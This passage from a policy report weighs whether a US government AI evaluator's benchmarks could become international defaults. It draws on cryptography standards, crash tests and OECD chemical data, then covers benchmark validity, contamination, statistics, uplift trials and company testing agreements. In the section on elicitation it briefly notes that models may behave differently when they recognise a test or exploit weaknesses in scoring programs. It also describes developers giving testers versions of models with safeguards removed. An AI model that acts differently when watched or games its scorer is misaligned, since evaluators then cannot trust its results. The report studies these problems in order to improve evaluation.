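NIST's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, then reviewed what had gone wrong. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that the expert reviewers blamed a lack of in-house expertise and too much trust in the NSA. The board's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate, and keep better public records of how it develops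 standards. The board accepted that NIST might ask the NSA for advice, but said NIST must be able to assess that advice and reject it. NIST had already published draft principles for developing such standards, and it reported back on the recommendations in February 2015.

The open process seems to have worked again when NIST held another public competition, this time for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers. A largely European team designed the main encryption method it selected. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) says people trust the resulting standards because of this openness. Taylor founded the office that became CAISI, so he is not a neutral judge of NIST, but his view is common among cryptographers.

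#### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to an ISO/IEC committee in 2014, and delegates from several allied countries objected.

One technical complaint was that the NSA had not explained its design choices, such as why it used a particular number of rounds (the repeated scrambling steps that make a cipher harder to break). When it finally circulated an explanation in 2017, critics found little new security analysis in it. But the discussion often returned to Dual_EC_DRBG. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers and pointed out that nobody had broken them, but he also said that trust in US government participants had vanished.

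The NSA tried to compromise by dropping the smaller and weaker versions. The votes of national bodies still hovered around the required two-thirds:

- early 2017: 15 in favour, 8 against
- late 2017: 15 in favour, 7 against
- early 2018: 14 in favour, 8 against

In April 2018, countries meeting in Wuhan voted 8 to 4, with 4 abstentions, to cancel the project. Tech Monitor reports that the NSA had refused to answer questions about part of Simon's design, and that the same standard already contained ciphers from Sony and the French company Orange. In a document for the committee, the NSA had attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit its ciphers. A skilled mathematician could check some of this, but nobody outside the NSA could check what it knew.

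Despite the refusal, ISO published two standards in November 2018 that use Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The working group had rejected the ciphers because confidence in them was too low for its standard; it did not find them insecure. In the coordination model's terms, the NSA's earlier conduct had raised other countries' distrust cost, and this was still hurting a separate NSA project more than four years after the Snowden disclosures.

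### Cryptographic modules and public procurement

Even a good cipher can leak its keys if a programmer implements it badly. FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. NIST and Canada's Communications Security Establishment have jointly run a validation programme for it since 1995. A vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module, and the two governments review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate.

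US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, so foreign suppliers also need a certificate to sell to them. Taylor credits this requirement with building the market for trustworthy modules, and wants federal buyers to do something similar for AI. He gives no figures for how much of the market would have existed anyway. But the mechanism is plausible, because federal demand gives vendors a reason to pay for tests, and their fees support laboratories that the government doesn't have to run. The US also shared the programme with Canada from the start, so one certificate served both governments.

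The requirements spread further than the certificates. ISO and IEC published their own version in 2006, and the current American standard, FIPS 140-3, refers to the international text. A country can therefore use essentially the same requirements without accepting a certificate from the American and Canadian governments.

The programme is slow, however. Validation can take many months, and a certificate covers a specific version of a module. Until a repaired version is validated, a vendor that finds a security flaw may have to choose between selling that version and selling the validated one.

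### Crash-test ratings

In 1979 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began publishing crash-test results to help people choose a car. It drove new models into a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour (56 km/h) and measured the forces on dummies in the front seats. The ratings gave manufacturers a reason to improve their cars, even though they didn't need a good rating to sell them.

Australia and Japan started similar programmes in the 1990s, and Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. China, Latin America and Southeast Asia followed later. Their tests differed from the American one. In Euro NCAP's original frontal test, for example, the car hit a crushable barrier at 64 km/h, with only 40 per cent of its width making contact.

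The tests differ in what they measure as well as in speed. When the whole front of a car hits a rigid wall, the car stops abruptly, which is a severe test of the seat belts and airbags. When only part of the front hits the barrier, that side absorbs most of the energy, and the test shows whether the passenger compartment keeps its shape. A car can do well on one test and badly on the other, so a five-star rating in America doesn't mean the same thing as a five-star rating in Europe.

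The car safety programmes earned trust at home even though they did not agree with one another. Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's first results and claimed that its criteria were too strict for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo earned four a few months later. The tests were easy to understand, and anyone with a laboratory and the money to buy a car could repeat them.

There was also little reason to share a test. Car buyers in France choose among the cars sold there and don't need to know how those compare with American models, so the network effect of a common rating mostly stops at the border. Each region also has its own roads, vehicles and safety laws. Manufacturers pay for the differences between tests, as they do with the two side-impact dummies. Australia did eventually align its programme with Europe's.

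AI models vary less by region than cars do. Companies in Lyon and Ohio can use the same model, so a common score is more useful for AI than for cars. Governments could still set separate national tests, and the history of car ratings suggests that they will adopt the idea of public testing but keep control of the tasks.

### Chemical safety data

A company that develops a new pesticide spends about €21.5 million testing its effects on health and the environment. If every country insisted on its own tests, the company would repeat much of this work, and laboratories would kill many more animals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data to prevent this. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes how it works.

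OECD members write common guidelines for each kind of test and share principles of good laboratory practice, which cover matters such as equipment, record-keeping and the care of animals. Each country inspects its own laboratories, and every ten years a team of foreign inspectors evaluates those inspections. A binding 1981 decision requires members to accept safety data from one another if the laboratory followed the guidelines and the principles. A company can notify the OECD if a country rejects its study.

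A country has to accept only the data, and it still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. This probably made the agreement much easier to reach, since no government gave up its power to ban a product.

The laboratory principles began as an American method. In the 1970s, US officials discovered that some laboratories had done safety studies badly or invented the results. The Food and Drug Administration proposed rules to stop this, and an American-led OECD expert group used them as the basis for the international principles. The United States got something close to its own method adopted abroad, but other governments helped write the final text and could inspect American arrangements in return.

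Since 1997, non-members have been able to join fully if they adopt the same methods and quality standards. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have done so.

#### What the system saves

The OECD estimates that its chemical safety programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. About two-thirds of the gross savings come from avoiding repeat tests of pesticides. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows the calculation. Companies introduce 11 new pesticides a year, each in an average of 3.5 regions, so they would face possible repeat tests in 2.5 regions beyond the first. The OECD assumes that without the system, regulators there would reject 35 per cent of the data:

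11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35 per cent comes from a survey of the industry, which benefits from the system and has to guess what would happen without it. The OECD considers the figure conservative, because countries would be unlikely to accept the other 65 per cent if it came from methods unlike their own. If the true share were 10 per cent, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, still several times the €8.4 million a year that the whole programme costs. So the system pays for itself, even though the exact total is doubtful.

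AI developers have less to gain from mutual acceptance now, because most countries don't require tests before a model goes on sale. The more governments that would otherwise require their own tests, the more developers save.

### Which conditions carry over to AI?

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered.

| Case | What outsiders could check | Foreign role | Tester's or designer's conflict of interest | Reason to use it | Outcome abroad |
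|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition tests | Method, but not photographs | Entrants | Small | Helps buyers compare products | Indian police used results, then met local resistance |
| AES | Design and reasons for choosing it | Entrants and critics | Small, because outsiders designed it | Free, fast, federal standard | Default in most countries |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Design, but not origin of the two points | ISO delegates | Large | Formal standard, payment to RSA | Adoption, then withdrawal |
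| Simon and Speck | Design, but few of the reasons for it | ISO delegates | Large | Suits small devices | Refusal in one standard, acceptance for radio tags |
| FIPS 140 | Requirements and certificates | Canada as partner | Moderate | US federal purchasing | Joint certificates with Canada, requirements in an ISO/IEC standard |
| Crash-test ratings | Method, and results by repeating the crash | None in the US programme | Small | Helps car buyers | Many programmes with different tests |
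| Chemical safety data | Guidelines and laboratory practice | Co-authors and inspectors | Shared control | Binding decision, lower costs | Acceptance of results in all adhering countries |

These are famous cases, and that biases the comparison. People write histories of standards that spread worldwide or ended in scandal, but rarely of standards that nobody used. Public procurement looks less powerful when FIPS 140 is not the only example. In 1990 the US government also began requiring its agencies to buy networking products that followed a set of international protocols called OSI. Buyers preferred the protocols that now run the internet, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. The three encryption cases also involve the same two agencies, so they are not independent evidence. With seven cases and at least five conditions, nobody can calculate how much each condition contributed.

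The NSA's ciphers and AES were all American proposals with public designs, and they went through some of the same institutions. They differed in who had designed them and in whether anyone would answer questions. This suggests that explaining the reasons for a design matters separately from publishing the design. CAISI could fairly easily publish its reasons for choosing tasks, but the other conditions are harder to reproduce.

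**Outside checks** carry over to AI benchmarks only in part. Taylor argues that CAISI should publish a set of its tests, and cites cryptography, where the algorithms are public, against the objection that this would help adversaries. The comparison works for test methods but less well for test questions. A cipher stays secure after its algorithm is published because each user keeps a separate key secret. A benchmark has no such key, and if its questions and answers get into a model's training data, the score becomes a poor measure of the model's ability.

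NIST's face recognition tests avoid this by using a public method and secret data. But NIST can keep the data secret because it runs each developer's program on its own computers. Most leading AI models stay on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the secret questions to the company or get special access. Face recognition tests also have definite right answers, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. NIST gets millions of suitable pictures from agencies that take them anyway, while experts have to write most of the difficult tasks used to test AI.

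**A foreign role** would work well in AI evaluation too. CAISI already tests Chinese models, and could publish results that show them beating American models. It could also invite foreign evaluators to write some of the tasks. That would resemble the chemical system more than the face recognition tests.

**Freedom from conflicts of interest** is harder to copy. NIST had no stake in who won its face recognition tests, while CAISI has to promote American AI as well as measure it. The NSA, whose involvement did so much damage in encryption, now decides which models cross the threshold in the government's classified cyber benchmarking. Foreign governments will remember that damage, however good the work is.

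Governments that buy AI can give vendors a reason to use a test. A federal requirement could create a market for AI testing, as FIPS 140 did for encryption modules, provided that the tests keep up with the products.

AI differs from these fields most in how quickly its products change. A pesticide is the same substance ten years after its safety tests, so a regulator can keep using the data. A car model stays on sale for years. Taylor estimates that AI developers release new models about every six months. Developers can also change an existing model without renaming it. If a certificate takes a year to issue, the version tested could no longer exist by then.

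A government can run a trusted test even when the technology changes quickly. Between 2014 and 2018, face recognition software became about 20 times better at finding the right person in a database, and NIST kept up. According to ID Tech Wire, it now accepts new software continuously, as long as a developer waits 120 days between submissions. But the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person didn't change. With AI, the abilities that governments care about change along with the models. A test of whether a chatbot can explain a cyberattack is little help in evaluating an agent that can carry one out.

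The chemical system has faced a milder version of this problem. Some of its test guidelines did not suit nanomaterials, very small particles that can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, so the OECD had to check which tests needed adapting or replacing. It could do this within the existing system because its members had agreed on how to run and inspect laboratories, as well as on particular tests. An agreement on how AI evaluators work would similarly outlast any set of questions. Building one may take a while. The OECD's cooperation on chemicals began in 1971, ten years before its members had to accept one another's data.

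## What makes a benchmark score sound enough to rely on?

If one AI model scores 60 per cent on a cyber benchmark and another scores 65 per cent, a ministry can't yet conclude that the second is better at breaking into networks. The questions may measure something else, or some of the official answers may be wrong. One of the models may have seen the questions during training. The evaluator may have worked harder to get good results from one model than from the other, or the five-point gap may be due to chance. Researchers have found all of these problems in real benchmarks, and a government that wants others to rely on its scores has to deal with each of them.

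### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is meant to measure. Nobody can measure "reasoning" or "cyber ability" directly, so benchmark writers have to choose tasks that they believe depend on the ability.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a procedure that Wallach and colleagues proposed in 2025. The test writer starts with a loose idea that people understand differently and narrows it to a definition that suits one purpose. The writer then designs the test and checks it against that definition. "Cyber ability", for example, can mean spotting a flaw in a page of code, writing a program that exploits the flaw, or working through a company's network for days without setting off an alarm. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security may give some evidence of the first ability but very little of the third.

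For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than half either had a disputed definition of the ability being tested or didn't define it, according to Branford and Kraft. For slightly under half, the benchmark's writers gave no argument or evidence that it measured what they said it did.

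Branford and Kraft's review doesn't quite support their conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless, because a test can be good even if its writers never defended it. But outsiders can't tell which of the undefended tests are good. This is one of the easier problems for a government to fix, since it can publish its definition and evidence along with the test.

Scoring can also make an otherwise reasonable test unreliable. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five popular safety benchmarks on 26 small models, producing more than 740,000 responses. In most of these benchmarks, a model gets a dangerous request and a second language model grades the reply. A safe refusal scores 1, a harmful answer scores 0, and anything unclear scores 0.5. Small models often reply with gibberish, which scores 0.5 even though it shows only that the model failed to handle the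 request.

Here is how much the half-points can matter for two invented models that each receive 100 dangerous requests:

| | Safe refusals | Unclear replies | Harmful answers | Average score | Score if unclear counts as safe | Score if unclear counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Model B** | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 90% | 30% |

Two models can tie, or either can win, depending on how the evaluator treats unclear replies. Shaik and colleagues found that unclear grades were common and that different reasonable ways of treating them changed the rankings considerably. They also ran a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero, largely because it kept writing things like "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C. Someone who saw only the score would think the model was extremely biased.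 These models are smaller than the ones the benchmarks' designers had in mind, and much smaller than the ones that worry governments, so the problem is probably milder at the frontier. The results are still a reason for caution about applying a test to a kind of model that nobody has tried it on.

The choice of questions also matters for a test meant to be used in many countries. Kraft and two other colleagues analysed 20 question-answering datasets in 2025 and found that several had too many questions about men and about Western places. An average can easily hide poor results on the topics that get fewer questions. If 50 of 1,000 questions concern East Africa, and a model gets 40 per cent of those right and 90 per cent of the others, its overall score is 87.5 per cent. A ministry in Nairobi would want to see the score for the East African questions separately.

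### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a repair, and a program then runs hidden tests to check whether it works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after paying 93 software developers to remove bad problems from a larger one, and it became one of the field's main measures of coding ability.

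In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the coding benchmark was no longer a useful measure. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that reject correct repairs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. For instance, a hidden test might require a function name that the bug description never mentioned.

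That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. The true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, but models usually solve those, so flaws of this kind should be rarer among them. Even so, this share is large compared with the gaps of a few points that developers advertise. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that has memorised the official repair can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

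Epoch AI, a research institute, had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, corrects the hardest part and reduces it from 50 problems to 43. The update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

Both organisations had used qualified people, so hiring experts is evidently not enough. The answers to hard questions are also difficult to check. While every model fails a question, nobody can tell from the scores whether the question is difficult or its answer key is wrong. The error may be noticed only when models have improved and someone asks why they all give the same "wrong" answer. A government should therefore expect to correct its benchmark after publication. It will need numbered versions, a way for outsiders to report mistakes, and money to rescore older models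 so that results stay comparable.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates the score, because the model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so contamination can happen by accident.

One way to detect contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both, so contamination does not always explain a high score.

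A developer can also get much of the benefit without copying any questions. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble problems in SWE-bench, the larger set from which OpenAI drew its version. The model then becomes good at that type of problem, but its score may overstate its ability at ordinary programming. Searching the training data for the exact questions would not reveal this.

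Evaluators have several ways to keep test questions out of training data, and all have drawbacks. They can add a marker to the files so that developers can filter them out, but this works only if developers do the filtering. They can write new questions every few months, but this costs money and makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one. Or they can keep the questions private, as NIST does with the photographs in its face recognition tests.

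In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which extends the approach to general AI models. It begins with vision language models, which take pictures as well as text, and with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, MeriTalk reports. There are two tracks:

- **Data providers** submit original datasets and tasks from their own field, and in return NIST tells them how leading models perform on them.
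- **Model providers** submit a model, and NIST tells them how it does across the collection and how it compares with other models.

According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers have no access to the datasets. The first track is clever because a hospital or a physics laboratory has expert knowledge that NIST lacks and gets something useful for sharing it. This track could also ease the shortage of people who can write difficult tasks. If NIST accepted datasets from foreign institutes, those institutes would also have a direct stake in the results.

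However, secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Verified because it was public, while Epoch kept most FrontierMath problems private and had to find errors with far fewer readers. A private test therefore needs auditors from outside the agency who read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many they found to be wrong. It also needs firm rules about access. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had promised only verbally not to train on it, and the dispute that followed damaged trust in the scores.

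### Elicitation and computing budgets

Two honest evaluators can give the same questions to the same model and get very different scores. One may let the model use a search engine, run its own code and try again after a mistake, while the other may allow only one answer and no tools.

The number of attempts has a large effect by itself. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

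1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent.

Both figures are correct. A company that wants a reliable assistant cares about the 20 per cent, while a government worried about attackers cares more about the 89 per cent, because attackers can try as often as they like.

A score also depends on the computing budget, which evaluators usually limit in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports UK AISI's tests of agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. When UK AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The tests therefore measured what the models could do within a token limit, not their full ability. Models can still be compared fairly if they have the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average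 number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for a model from 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026.

An evaluator comparing models should give each the same budget and similar tools. Finding out how dangerous a model could be calls for a different test, in which the evaluator should spend as much as a serious attacker would and adapt the tools to that model. A government could serve both purposes by publishing scores at several budgets, which would also show readers whether performance was still rising at the largest one.

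Evaluators also need to know exactly which model they are testing. Branford and Kraft note that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said the company's team used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results. Even the right version may behave differently when it recognises a test, or exploit a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the task.

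### Uncertainty

NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars. This appears to be normal practice, since Bean and colleagues found that only about 16 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed came with statistical tests for comparing models.

CAISI and another part of NIST addressed this question in NIST AI 800-3, a technical report from February 2026. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains that a score can be used to measure two things. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, of which the test is a sample. People who quote a score usually mean generalised accuracy. A ministry, for example, wants to know how well a model does cyber work in general, rather than how it does on 200 particular questions.

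#### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of 200 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from the wider population. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6.8 percentage points, so the model's generalised accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 67 per cent.

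A rival now scores 65 per cent on a separate sample of 200 questions. The margin for the difference between the two is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5 points. The observed difference is only 5 points, so the evaluator can't tell the models apart. With the same scores, each model would need about 720 questions before a 5-point gap stood out from chance.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because neither can get an easier set by luck. If they disagree on only 20 of the 200, with the rival right on 15 and the first model on 5, the margin of error for the difference falls to about 4.3 points, and the 5-point lead just exceeds it. If they disagree on 60, with the rival right on 35 and the first model on 25, the scores are still 65 and 60 per cent, but the margin is about 7.6 points, which is larger than the lead. Readers can't calculate this margin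 if the evaluator publishes only the two totals.

#### Repeating the test

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators can also run the whole test again. The benefit depends on the source of the errors. A model that always gets the same 120 questions right and the same 80 wrong will score 60 per cent every time. The evaluator then knows its benchmark accuracy exactly, but the margin of error for generalised accuracy stays at 6.8 points because a different sample might have had more questions the model can answer.

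Another model might have a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right. Its score would change from run to run, and averaging ten runs would reduce the margin of error from 6.8 points to about 2.1. The extra runs would improve both kinds of accuracy because every question is equally hard for this model. Real models fall between these extremes.

The simple formula gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy because it includes chance variation in which questions the writers chose. Using a suitable method for each comparison, NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, but not over the wider population of such questions. A model can therefore beat another on this test without being shown to be better at science.

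#### What a mixed model adds

NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates the generalised linear mixed model, a standard technique in other fields that few AI evaluators use. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question at the same time. A simple version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty,

where *p* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27 per cent chance if the difficulty is 2. The model is "mixed" because it treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population, while it estimates each AI model's ability as a fixed quantity.

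NIST applied the technique to results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the simpler methods, but with narrower margins of error. It also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. That could mean that different things are hard for people and models, or that the labels are wrong. Auditors can also use the estimates for single questions to decide which ones to check first, because a supposedly easy question that strong models keep failing may have a faulty answer key.

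The technique can also separate the two sources of error. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One task has word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. For the table task, a company could find out which questions cause trouble. On the logic task, it would more often get different answers to the same question, so it would do better to ask each question several times.

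The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across questions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data. They can't use statistics to check whether the questions resemble the real work, and margins of error don't account for a bad answer key or contamination.

### NIST's draft practices

NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated benchmark evaluations, divides the work into three stages. In the first, evaluators define their objective and select benchmarks. Defining the objective first is sensible, because an evaluator who starts with a famous benchmark will be tempted to define the objective as whatever that benchmark measures. For example, a bank that wants AI help with customer complaints should first decide what a good reply looks like, and may then find that no public benchmark measures that.

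In the second stage, evaluators choose the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, then run the evaluation. A small coding mistake at this stage can ruin a result. In the third stage, they analyse and report the results. The report should include the uncertainty and enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. A reader can then trace a surprising score to the stage that produced it. For instance, two laboratories might agree on the objective and the statistics but find that one had allowed ten times as many tokens as the other.

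Scholars at Princeton University argued in *NIST benchmark reliability*, their comment on the agency's draft, that accuracy is not enough. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and measured reliability in twelve ways taken from safety-critical engineering. In the study behind the comment, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) found that recent models had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. An agent that fails the same fifth of its tasks every time has the same accuracy as one that fails a fifth of them unpredictably, but a user can plan around the first. The scholars call their findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks, but the omission of reliability is serious for anyone who buys an agent based on one score.

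Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. Its questions to commenters included which practices were already established and which were only emerging, so it knows that the field is unsettled. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, which is a missed opportunity, because public criticism did much to build trust in the AES cipher. The draft has influence anyway, and the Network's guide (NAAIMES 2026) refers readers to it on testing agents.

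### Effects on people

All the tests so far measure what a model does on its own. A government worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks mostly wants to know how much more a person could do with the model's help. SP 2400-801, a draft that NIST published in November 2026, calls this the uplift to a human user. Researchers normally measure it by deciding at random who gets the model and comparing how well people do with and without it.

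An example from biology shows why the two kinds of measurement can give different results. In 2025, Götting and colleagues gave virologists and AI models the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. The experts averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. These scores alone do not show that such a model could turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

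In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site and its partners tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks related to making a virus. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the group with AI finished the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little. Only about nine people across both groups finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

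A benchmark leaves out several things that affect whether good answers lead to a finished job. The user has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer, and have the manual skill to follow a good one. The user might also have found the same information on the internet. A trial includes all of these factors and shows whether the answers help beginners or only people who are already skilled.

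People's own impressions are a poor substitute for a trial. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and are long out of date, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is the more lasting lesson.

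Trials are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so the tasks have to be harmless substitutes. By the time Active Site reported its trial results, developers had released much stronger models. A benchmark can produce a first result within days, and a government could reserve trials for the risks where models have begun to score well on benchmarks.

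### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer distinguish between them. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This took 14 months, less than half the time it usually takes to develop an international standard.

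Small faults also matter more near the top of the scale. If the answer key is wrong for 4 of 200 questions, this hardly affects a comparison between models scoring 40 and 60 per cent, but it could account for the whole difference between models scoring 96 and 98 per cent.

Saturation is less of a problem when a test only has to show whether a model has reached some level of ability. If several models can carry out a certain cyberattack from start to finish, that is important for a government to know, even if the test can't rank them. The government then needs a harder test to measure further progress.

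A default benchmark can also become unusable because of the software it depends on. Many developers measure offensive language with RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on an outside service, the Perspective API, to score replies. Branford and Kraft note that the service is due to close. Anyone who wants to continue the series of scores will need a new scorer, which may grade the same replies differently.

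School examiners can't reuse last year's paper but still want comparable marks, so they put some old questions in each new paper and use these to work out how hard the new ones are. AI evaluators could do the same using the ability and difficulty estimates in a mixed model, as long as the old questions had not leaked, since leaked questions look easier than they are. A government could then replace its questions every few months and keep the same scale. Other countries would adopt the scale, the rules for writing and checking questions, and the reporting method, all of which could plausibly last long enough to go through a standards committee.

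## Why would AI companies accept a government's tests?

The companies behind most of the leading AI models keep them on their own servers, and US law does not require them to show a model to officials before release. CAISI therefore depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation. A global default depends on it too, because other countries are unlikely to adopt an American test of frontier models if the frontier developers won't take it.

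### What companies gain

Some of what a company needs to know about its own model is secret. A chemist on its safety team can check a model's answer about nerve agents against the published literature, but it takes a government specialist with access to classified information to tell whether the answer reveals something that only weapons programmes know. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a tool it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The tool sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones, and Anthropic's engineers needed the agency to tell them which questions were worrying. Anthropic said the tool got 96 per cent right in early tests.

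Companies also get free help from skilled attackers, and a flaw costs much less to repair before millions of people use the product.

Companies may also accept a government's tests because the tests can make their safety claims more credible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubts about whether an AI system is trustworthy can discourage people from using it. A bank will discount a developer's own safety claims, since every developer makes them. It has more reason to believe an outside tester, if that tester would also have reported bad news. CAISI has published little about American models, so for now a company can tell customers that the government tested its model, but not much about how the model did.

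A company might also hope to take one test instead of many. Suppose five governments each want a model for 30 days before its release. Running the tests one after another would take 150 days, most of the six months or so before the company's next model. Running them all at once would take 30 days, but the company would have to support five teams of testers. If the other four governments accepted the first government's result, the company would deal with only one team.

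This benefit is small while few governments ask for tests, but interest is growing. In November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, backed a declaration in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US government have not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

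### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined in May 2026.

Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before public release, assess them again afterwards, and do joint research with the developers. NIST says the aims include voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of international competition in AI. The companies presumably care more about the product improvements.

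Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could explain it without them. With the modified version, the tester can measure what an attacker could get from the model by stealing it or bypassing its safeguards. Testing the normal version as well shows how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

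Specialists from other parts of the government can join in through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the taskforce's members as the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The Biden administration set up the taskforce in November 2024, though the article presents it as new. Through TRAINS, a company can draw on expertise that CAISI's small staff lacks, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. But TRAINS also means that an unreleased model may reach an intelligence agency and the military, which have interests of their own.

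By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's announcement does not give the number done before release or the number for each company. The total suggests that developers find the tests useful or at least tolerable. It is weak evidence that the tests are thorough, because a quick check of one ability may count the same as weeks of work.

### What companies have fixed

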